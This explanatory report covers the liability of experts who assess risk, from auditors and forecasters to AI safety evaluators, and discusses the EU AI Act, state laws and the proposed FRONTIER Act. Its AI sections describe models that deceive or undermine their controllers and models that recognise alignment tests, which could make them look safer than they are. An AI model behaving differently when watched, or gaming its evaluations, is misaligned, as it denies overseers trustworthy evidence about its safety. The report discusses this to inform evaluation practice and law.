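# Legal liability of experts who certify or forecast risk, from earthquakes and audits to AI safety evaluations

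## What it means to hold a risk assessor responsible

An assessor is anyone who tells other people how large a risk is, such as a seismologist, weather forecaster, credit rating agency, auditor or product certifier. Liability law determines when an assessor who turns out to be wrong must pay compensation, accept a penalty or, in rare cases, go to prison. Courts developed most of this law during the twentieth century, largely in disputes over money that people lost after trusting a report. Questions of liability now also arise for AI evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's AI systems or review its safety practices and report what they find.

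A risk assessor's liability is hard to judge because the work involves uncertainty. When a bridge collapses, its designer has usually made a mistake, but a forecaster who gave an event a 2% chance may have made no mistake even if the event happens. Courts therefore need a way to tell a careless assessment from an unlucky one. They must also decide which of an assessment's many readers may sue over it.

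### Four kinds of assessment

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. It is wrong when the probability is too high or too low given what the forecaster could have known. The next day's weather can't show whether the forecast was wrong, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers with letters, typically from AAA for the safest down to D for those already in default. The grades rank borrowers by risk but don't specify how often borrowers in each grade will default. Ratings can therefore be wrong in their order, if borrowers with better grades default more often than those with worse ones, or in their level, if the order is right but borrowers in every grade default more often than investors had good reason to expect.

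An audit opinion is an accountant's judgement that a company's accounts are fairly stated. It covers a past period, so a company can collapse a month after receiving a correct opinion. The opinion is wrong if the accounts contain an error or fraud large enough to matter to a reader. A careful auditor can still miss such an error or fraud, because the company supplies the records.

A certifier is an assessor who issues a certificate declaring that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. The certificate is false if the product fails the standard, but it can also be true and of little use. For example, a cycle helmet may pass every test in a standard that does not test for side impacts. The certifier has then made no mistake about the helmet, and the complaint should go to whoever wrote the standard.

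These differences matter in court because they affect whether an expert witness can later check the assessor's statement against the facts at the time it was made. The witness can do this for an audit by re-examining the ledgers, or for a helmet certification by retesting the helmet, but not for a single forecast or for most ratings.

### Negligence and its neighbours

Most claims against assessors are for negligence, meaning carelessness that the law makes a person pay for. The claimant must show a duty, a breach of it, causation and loss. Goldberg and Zipursky wrote in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001) that every American state uses these four elements, "with perhaps two exceptions". English law is much the same.

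Suppose a driver takes her car to a garage for a brake check. The mechanic tells her the brakes are sound. A week later they fail and she hits a wall.

The mechanic owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a particular person or class of people. This element is easy to establish here because, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, with or without a contract. A pedestrian hit by the car could rely on the same duty.

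Breach means falling below the standard of care, which for a professional is the care a reasonably competent member of the profession would have taken. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025), a model jury instruction, defines the standard for doctors as the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful practitioners would use in similar circumstances. If the mechanic checked everything a competent mechanic checks and the fault was hidden inside a hose, there was no breach, even though the statement "the brakes are sound" was false.

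There is no causation if the driver had fallen asleep and would have hit the wall even with perfect brakes. Under California's instruction for claims against lawyers, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 601. Legal Malpractice* (2024), a lawyer's conduct likewise did not cause harm that would have occurred anyway. The loss is the driver's injury and the wrecked car. If she had found the fault in her driveway before any crash, she would have been frightened but would have had no injury to sue over.

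Suppose the mechanic instead writes a report on a used car, the seller shows it to a buyer, and the buyer pays £3,000 too much because the report missed the rust. This is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The American casebook chapter *Economic Harm* explains that courts have protected people less fully against this kind of loss than against physical harm. One reason is that a report can reach thousands of readers who use it in different ways, while a bad brake job can only hurt people near the car.

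The car buyer would sue for negligent misstatement, which is a careless statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Relying on a statement means acting, or refraining from acting, because of it. In England the claim dates from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising firm lost money after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the firm's customers. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care in such a case, but the advertising firm still lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*, an article based on the trial transcript, argues that the bank had not been careless.

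A claimant must prove more than that a statement was unfounded. In the UK Supreme Court case *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), an Italian bank had vouched for a gambler for up to £1.6 million although it held no account for him. His cheques bounced and the club lost £802,940. Both sides agreed that the bank had no reasonable basis for its reference. The club still recovered nothing, because an associated company had asked for the reference without mentioning the club, and the bank had not assumed responsibility to a business it did not know was involved.

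In *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a lender by email that the whole loan was being repaid, and could not later explain the mistake. The lender gave up its security over the borrower's property, and the borrower later went into liquidation. A lower court awarded the lender £369,811. The UK Supreme Court overturned the award because a prudent lender would have checked its own file, so it was unreasonable to rely on the email alone.

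Some liability requires fraud or gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness. Fraud is a false statement by someone who knows it is false, or does not care whether it is true, and intends others to act on it. A mechanic who signs the report without opening the bonnet may be committing fraud. Gross negligence is carelessness far below the professional standard, but without intent, such as testing only one brake out of four. Contracts and statutes that excuse ordinary carelessness often do not excuse gross negligence.

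Strict liability does not require carelessness, so the mechanic would have to pay even for the fault hidden in the hose. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe the courts as quite hesitant to add other activities.

The law can also protect an assessor. An immunity bars a claim even if the assessor was careless. A safe harbour protects an assessor only if the assessor meets stated requirements, such as following an approved test method.

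### Who can bring an assessor to account

A lawsuit by an injured reader is only one of the ways in which an assessor may have to answer for an error.

| Route | Who starts it | What they must prove | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | The client who ordered the assessment | The assessor broke a term of the contract, often a promise to use reasonable care and skill | Damages, up to any cap in the contract |
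| Outsider's claim | Someone who relied on the assessment, or whom the assessed product injured | Duty, breach, causation and loss; or fraud | Damages |
| Criminal prosecution | A public prosecutor | Every element of an offence such as fraud or manslaughter, to a much higher degree of certainty than in a civil claim | A fine or prison |
| Regulatory penalty | A government agency | Breach of a statute or rule | A fine, an order to change practices, or loss of a licence |
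| Professional discipline | A professional body, often after a complaint | Conduct that falls short of the profession's own rules | A reprimand, suspension or expulsion |

The client and the assessor can negotiate in advance the scope of the work, who may see the report, and how much the assessor will pay if the report is wrong. An outsider has made no such agreement and has not paid the assessor, so disputes over whether the assessor owed a duty tend to involve outsiders. Criminal cases over an honest misjudgement are rare, though Italian prosecutors brought one against seven men after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009.

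The routes also differ in whether they require harm. A negligence claim requires a loss, and a manslaughter charge requires a death, but regulators and professional bodies can often act without either. They can punish an auditor for empty working papers even if the accounts happened to be correct. This lets them discipline careless assessors who were lucky enough to cause no harm and who hardly ever end up in civil court.

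### Why one bad outcome proves little

If an engineer inspects 100 dams and correctly gives each a 2% chance of failing within ten years, the engineer should expect about two to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one dam fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An engineer who has made no mistake should therefore expect to face residents of a flooded town who remember hearing that a failure was unlikely.

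The dam's failure gives an observer some reason to suspect that the engineer's figure of 2% was too low, since a failure would have been five times as likely if the true risk was 10%. But it doesn't show whether a competent engineer with the same information would have given the same figure. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, makes the statistical point that forecasts strictly between 0% and 100% "cannot be evaluated strictly as correct or incorrect", and that judging the system behind them takes many cases. Under California's jury instruction 602, reproduced in Forms Workflow's *Success Not Required*, a professional is not necessarily negligent just because the work was unsuccessful.

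A long run of forecasts can reveal much more. An assessor is well calibrated if, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines it, events given a probability of x occur in about 100·x percent of the cases. With the dams, six or more failures would come about by luck only about 1.5% of the time if the 2% figures were right, so six failures would be strong evidence that the figures were too low. (If one earthquake could bring down several dams together, failures come in clusters and even six would prove less.)

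A small number of forecasts reveals little about an assessor's accuracy. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920 in which rain fell on 8 of the 15 days with a forecast of 40 to 49%, or 53% of them. If the true chance of rain had been 45% on each day, eight or more of the 15 days would still be wet about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low. An assessor of rare catastrophes may issue only a handful of forecasts a year and could retire before building a record long enough to test.

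An engineer can also be well calibrated without being skilled. One who inspects no dams and gives each the historical average of 2% may be perfectly calibrated, but a useful engineer separates dangerous dams from safe ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that, on questions about unlikely events, quoting the base rate can score better on calibration than a real attempt at prediction.

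One common measure that rewards this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. If two of the 100 dams fail, the office-bound engineer scores 0.0196. A colleague who gave 20% to ten dams, including the two that failed, and 0% to the rest scores 0.016. Both are calibrated and the colleague knows more, but their scores differ by only 0.0036. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that events of middling probability dominate the score, which makes it a poor guide to skill at forecasting rare ones.

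The choice of cases matters as much as their number. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added a large fixed amount to each of those forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the cases with the highest outcomes, roughly the top 5%, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Anyone who examines forecasts only after disasters will find that the alarmist did best, and forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate risks. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) proposes grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. For example, an evaluator would take all the years with a forecast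 10% chance of a financial crisis and check whether a crisis came in about a tenth of them.

Litigation selects cases in the way Tichy warns against, because nobody sues over the 98 dams that held. As a safeguard, the law requires courts to judge breach by what the defendant knew, or should have known, beforehand. American courts often express reasonable care through Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L. All three values are supposed to be assessed as they stood before the event.

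People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students near-identical evidence about a city drawbridge. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so by Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had happened, and 57% of them found that the city should have hired one. A warning from the judge about hindsight made almost no difference (56% with it, 58% without).

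The jurors were students who did not deliberate together, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the committee may have been too relaxed about the danger. But the general effect is well supported. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found that its 692 participants rated the same medical decision as worse when it turned out badly, even those who said that outcomes should not count.

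The danger is greater for assessors because the dispute is about probability itself. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), Jaeger ran five experiments with 1,046 participants and found that the probability of harm influenced lay judgements of reasonableness more than the cost of precautions or the size of the loss did. Jaeger told participants the probability, but in a trial over a forecast the two sides would dispute it in front of people who already know that the event happened. An assessor's best protection against a finding of breach is probably a dated record of the data, the method and the doubts, made before anyone knew the outcome.

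## What AI evaluators and certifiers do, and the rules they work under

AI evaluators look for dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI models. They may test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its users. Some also review how the developer monitors its models and responds when something goes wrong. Evaluators usually issue a written opinion rather than a certificate, because the field has no agreed safety standard for models.

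### Who assesses AI systems, and who pays

Nonprofits and government bodies do much of the evaluation of the most advanced models. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how well models can act on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research tests whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers pay for its tests.

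Businesses are entering the field too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also works with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Large accounting firms such as PwC sell assurance services for AI. Germany's TÜV companies, which already inspect cars and medical devices, have formed a joint venture to prepare for certifying AI under European law.

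Some AI evaluators take no fee from the developer they assess, whereas accounting firms normally charge the companies they audit. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is not charging OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for an assessment that starts in December 2026. OpenAI covers only the cost of computing, equipment and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under Anthropic's test of independence, an evaluator should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

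A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the developer, but an evaluator who works for free still faces legal risk. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* could have owed a duty of care even though it gave its reference for free.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a model can do harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by querying the model. Third, the model may detect that it is being tested.

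Developers have since given evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" (the reasoning a model produces before answering). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

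In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching the access its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

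Anthropic compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but METR has less power because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

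Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and must approve each team member. Transluce writes that this "is not comparable to" employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's longer arrangement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months.

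OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

An evaluator's right to disclose restrictions matters legally as well as scientifically. If an evaluator finds a serious danger, the developer redacts it, and the evaluator publishes the reassuring remainder under its own name, the report could mislead readers even if every sentence is true. An evaluator that knows this and says nothing comes close to meeting the legal definition of fraud. Warning readers that something was removed gives them a reason not to rely on the report too heavily.

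Transluce's published terms include nothing on who would pay if its report turned out to be wrong, though the contract itself may. A contract could cap what the evaluator owes the developer, or make the developer cover the evaluator's legal costs if a third party sues, but neither term would bind an injured third party.

### What readers get from an evaluator

An evaluator's conclusion is often narrower than headlines about it suggest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, so readers could not safely apply its conclusion to newer models.

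For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than it had under the October terms. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier risk report, similarly lists METR's private evidence, including five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

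These statements work partly as disclaimers. They tell readers what the evaluator examined, when, and how far an outsider can check the reasoning. However, they do not refuse all responsibility, as the disclaimer that protected the bank from liability in *Hedley Byrne* did. A court could consider an evaluator's stated limits when deciding whether a reader relied on the report reasonably, but it would not have to treat them as a denial that the evaluator owed anyone a duty.

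Readers would find reports easier to compare if evaluators used a common scale. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited period. The paper recommends it as a baseline for advanced AI developers in general.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
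- **AAL-3** requires deeper access and stronger evidence again.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe a system is, so a dangerous model could receive an excellent AAL-4 audit. The scale could help courts decide what standard of care applies. It would be unfair to fault an evaluator that openly sold a short AAL-1 audit for missing a deception that only AAL-4 work could uncover.

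### How a careful evaluator can be wrong

Attackers can try far more often than an evaluator can test. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with 300 cyberattacks and never gets useful help. A model that helps with 1% of such requests would still produce this result about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1%. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 requests would get useful help nearly 100 times.

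An evaluator's report can also be right about the model on the day of the test but wrong about what happens later, because the test conditions may not last. The developer might change the model the following week or connect it to new tools. Attackers might find a way round its safeguards, or combine its answers with expertise the testers lacked.

A newer problem is test awareness, where a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This does not mean that the model behaved differently in all those cases, but if suspicion does improve a model's behaviour, a test will make the model look safer than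 it is.

An evaluator could try to solve this by examining only the cases where the model showed no suspicion. At a suspicion rate of 96%, that leaves about four cases in every hundred. If the model misbehaved in 10% of unsuspecting cases, the evaluator would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no misbehaviour in those four. With 1,000 cases, the evaluator would have about 40 to examine and would miss the problem only about 1.5% of the time. This method assumes that the model's suspicions appear in its chain of thought, which may not always be true.

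The field has no settled methods yet for dealing with these problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. She writes that developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

The standard of care is difficult to apply because evaluators have few shared practices for an expert witness to describe. But evaluators now know that a model may recognize when it is being tested. An evaluator that ignored this possibility would be easier to call careless than one that measured it, reported the result and made its conclusion more cautious, even if both missed the same danger.

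### The example evaluator

Liability rules are easier to compare when applied to the same facts, so this report uses a hypothetical AI evaluator, called the example evaluator. A developer pays it $500,000 to assess a new model and gives it access for four weeks. The evaluator carries $10 million of liability insurance. It reports that the model gives no material help in attacking hospital networks.

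The report is wrong. Attackers use the model to shut down several hospitals. A patient dies, the hospitals lose $300 million, and investors who read the report lose money.

The hospitals' loss is 600 times the evaluator's fee and 30 times its insurance coverage. A court order to pay in full would almost certainly bankrupt the evaluator, and the hospitals would recover only a small part of their loss.

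The facts don't establish whether the evaluator was careless. It might have skipped obvious tests, or it might have worked well and missed the danger for one of the reasons above. There were three kinds of loss. The patient suffered physical harm but had probably never heard of the report. The investors, who had read it, suffered pure economic loss. The hospitals' $300 million may include some damage to computers and data, but much of it is probably income lost while they were closed.

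### Certifiers and manufacturers in European law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to show that "high-risk" AI systems meet its requirements before selling them. Companies can check many of these systems themselves. Others, including AI in many medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have designated to check products. General-purpose models such as Claude or ChatGPT do not need this certificate.

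Article 31(9) of the Act requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate" liability insurance for their assessments, unless the member state accepts liability or carries out the assessment itself. The article sets no minimum amount. If the example evaluator were a notified body, someone would have to decide whether $10 million of insurance was appropriate for a system that could cause $300 million of damage.

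A duty to hold insurance does not make the notified body liable to anyone. The insurer pays only if another rule, usually in national law, gives the injured person a claim. Women with defective French breast implants spent years in court over whether they had such a claim against the German notified body involved.

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Importers, and in some cases distributors and online platforms, can also be liable. The directive does not make certifiers or evaluators liable, so anyone who wants to sue one has to use ordinary national law.

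Under the directive, the dead patient's family could sue the developer without proving carelessness, but they would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. The attackers' part in the death would not reduce what the developer owed the family. The hospitals could not use the directive if they were companies or public bodies, because it compensates only individual people. The investors could not use it either, because it does not cover pure economic loss.

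### American states

American states have started to require or experiment with outside assessment of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits begin in 2028. They will give evaluators steady work, but will also produce signed reports each year that a claimant can compare with later events.

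Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. The idea comes largely from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it to lawmakers. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

California considered a more ambitious version in SB 813, which failed. The original bill would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by their AI.

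That defence was for developers, whereas immunity would protect evaluators. If the developer had the defence, the hospitals would struggle to win a case against the developer and would have more reason to sue the example evaluator. Immunity for the evaluator would leave the hospitals to pursue the developer. A law that gave both protections could leave the hospitals with nobody to sue except the attackers, who are unlikely to pay.

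### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set up a national system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties took the bill from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The bill would create two jobs for outside assessors, and the largest developers would need both. A compliance auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough.

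| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the assessor judges | Whether the developer substantially followed its own framework | Whether its precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate |
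| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Government licence | No | Yes |
| What the lead assessor signs | A certification of the audit's results | A certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that it followed the rules |
| Immunity from lawsuits | None | Yes, for losses from catastrophic risks |

A developer could pay its compliance auditor as long as the payment did not depend on the audit's result. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other.

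An IVO would have stronger rights than evaluators now get by contract. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on that access. The report would go to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests, but officials could challenge excessive redactions.

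If the IVO decided that an earlier finding of adequate precautions was no longer valid, it would have to file a new report within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The person signing the IVO's report must certify that it is accurate, and the bill does not add "to the best of my knowledge". No honest evaluator could be certain of that, given test awareness and the other problems above. But the bill forbids only *knowing* misrepresentations and omissions, so someone who signed a report without knowing it was inaccurate would not break that rule.

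#### Losing a licence

The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence on any of six grounds:

- The plan that the IVO submitted to get its licence was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work.
- It lost its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified did not have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.
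- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the bill.

Under the fourth ground, an IVO could lose its licence without having been careless, for example by missing a flaw that any competent evaluator would have missed. It could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report every weakness they can find, including minor ones.

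The bill defines precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could meet the test and still carry some chance of disaster. A disaster would therefore not automatically prove that the precautions were unacceptable. The government, like a court, would have difficulty telling a bad assessment from an unlucky one.

#### Immunity and its exception

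Section 5(q) would make a licensed IVO immune from all claims, under federal or state law, for losses that result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" in a model it assessed. An IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment would keep this immunity even if it later lost the licence. The wording is broad enough to cover claims by the developer that hired the IVO as well as by third parties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rest of section 5 at some length but does not mention the immunity.

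The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a law that protects vaccine makers and others during public health emergencies. Gross negligence is not enough under that law, which requires that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

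The injured person or their family would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that had followed its duties under the bill and the government's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The bill makes no exception for financial losses, even if the IVO lied.

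The bill also sets no fines for IVOs, although developers could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. An IVO that lied would lose its licence, and prosecutors might be able to charge the people involved under the general law against false statements to the federal government.

The immunity probably would not help the example evaluator, even if it had a licence. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One death and $300 million are well below those thresholds, and the investors' losses would not count if they came from a fall in share prices. An IVO's lawyers could argue that the model carried a catastrophic risk and that the smaller attack was "relating to" it, but the more natural reading is that no such risk had materialised.

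On that reading, an IVO would be more exposed to lawsuits if an attack seriously injured 40 people than if it injured 60. If the hospital attack had injured 60, the hospitals and the investors could not sue the IVO, and the patient's family could do so only by proving willful misconduct.

Developers get no such protection, so the hospitals and the family could still sue the developer under ordinary state law, which the bill mostly leaves unchanged. But the bill would block states from imposing their own rules on developers about outside audits, risk disclosure and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of the laws the provision targets, so the bill could keep Illinois's audits from starting.

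The FRONTIER Act is not close to becoming law. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill from the summer had reached the House floor, and no vote on the FRONTIER Act has been reported since. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

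For now, an American evaluator works under its contract and ordinary state law. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued an AI evaluator over a wrong assessment. This is little reassurance to evaluators, because few outsiders have yet suffered a large loss that they could blame on an evaluator's report. The first court to hear such a lawsuit would have to apply rules from cases about other kinds of assessors.

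## Three views on how assessors should answer for errors

Proposals for handling wrong assessments mostly rely on one of three remedies. Some scholars want assessors, or their insurers, to pay for the losses. Others want to protect assessors from lawsuits so that they keep doing the work and speak frankly. A third group would rely mainly on licences, supervision and published methods. Many writers combine two or all three.

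### Assessors or their backers should pay

An assessor can sometimes prevent a harm when the threat of punishment would not deter the wrongdoer. The managers of a failing company may commit fraud because they have little left to lose, but they may need an accountant's signature before they can sell shares. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. The accountant is a gatekeeper because withholding the signature can block the sale. An accountant gains only a fee from the fraud and could lose many other clients, so a modest threat of liability may be enough to make them refuse.

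AI evaluators only partly fit this theory. An evaluator can't stop a release by withholding a report that is voluntary. Kraakman was also writing about misconduct, whereas the developer in the hospital example may have been honest. If so, liability would have to work by making the evaluator search harder for problems.

#### When an extra check is worth making

Suppose an extra check costs an assessor $200,000 and cuts the chance of missing a serious fault from 5% to 2%. If the assessor expects to pay an amount D for each miss, the check saves it 0.03 × D on average. The assessor therefore saves money by making the check only if D is more than $200,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $6.7 million.

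D is an average over all misses, including those that never lead to a lawsuit. If only one miss in four leads to a payment, that payment would have to be about $27 million. D also includes business the assessor loses after a scandal.

By the same calculation, the check is worth $200,000 to everyone else only if a miss would do at least $6.7 million of harm. This is why the legal scholar Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, follows the economic rule that the expected penalty should equal the expected harm. Assessors will skip useful checks if they expect to pay less than the harm, and run wasteful ones if they expect to pay more.

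In theory, negligence law produces the same result. Under Hand's formula, an assessor is careless for skipping the check only if a miss would cause more than $6.7 million in harm. But negligence, unlike strict liability, requires a court to work out, years later, which checks a careful assessor would have made and what those checks would have found.

Earlier scholars often argued that reputation made liability mostly unnecessary, because an auditor with hundreds of clients would not risk their trust to please one of them. Partnoy replied that a firm's reputation is an asset like any other, and that a rational firm will use it up when the profit is large enough. The example evaluator earns $500,000 per contract, so it would have to lose more than 13 contracts before its lost revenue reached $6.7 million. Its lost profit would be smaller still. (Nonprofit evaluators may care about accuracy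 for reasons that have nothing to do with revenue, and the calculation leaves those out.)

#### Partnoy's percentage and Coffee's cap

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy proposed strict liability for the banks, accountants and law firms that help companies issue securities, meaning that a firm could not avoid liability by proving it had been careful. If a company paid damages for securities fraud, each of these firms would pay an agreed share, such as 10%. The firms would have to publish their shares in advance, and the law would set a minimum, perhaps the firm's fee or 1% to 5% of the damages.

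Partnoy's main concern was the cost of arguing about care. American securities law gives these firms a "due diligence" defence if they can prove they investigated reasonably. He argued that the defence encourages them to bill many hours for work of little value to investors, and then leads to expensive disputes over whether the work was enough. One of his examples is the food company Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly disabled accounting software and kept a second set of books to fool the auditors. Uncovering this would have cost the auditors a great deal, and a trial over whether they should have done so would have helped nobody. Under Partnoy's plan, they would have paid their share without such a trial.

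Investors could also use the published percentage to judge how confident an assessor was in its own work. An AI evaluator could likewise state in its report that it would pay, say, 3% of any damages the developer owed for a danger the report missed.

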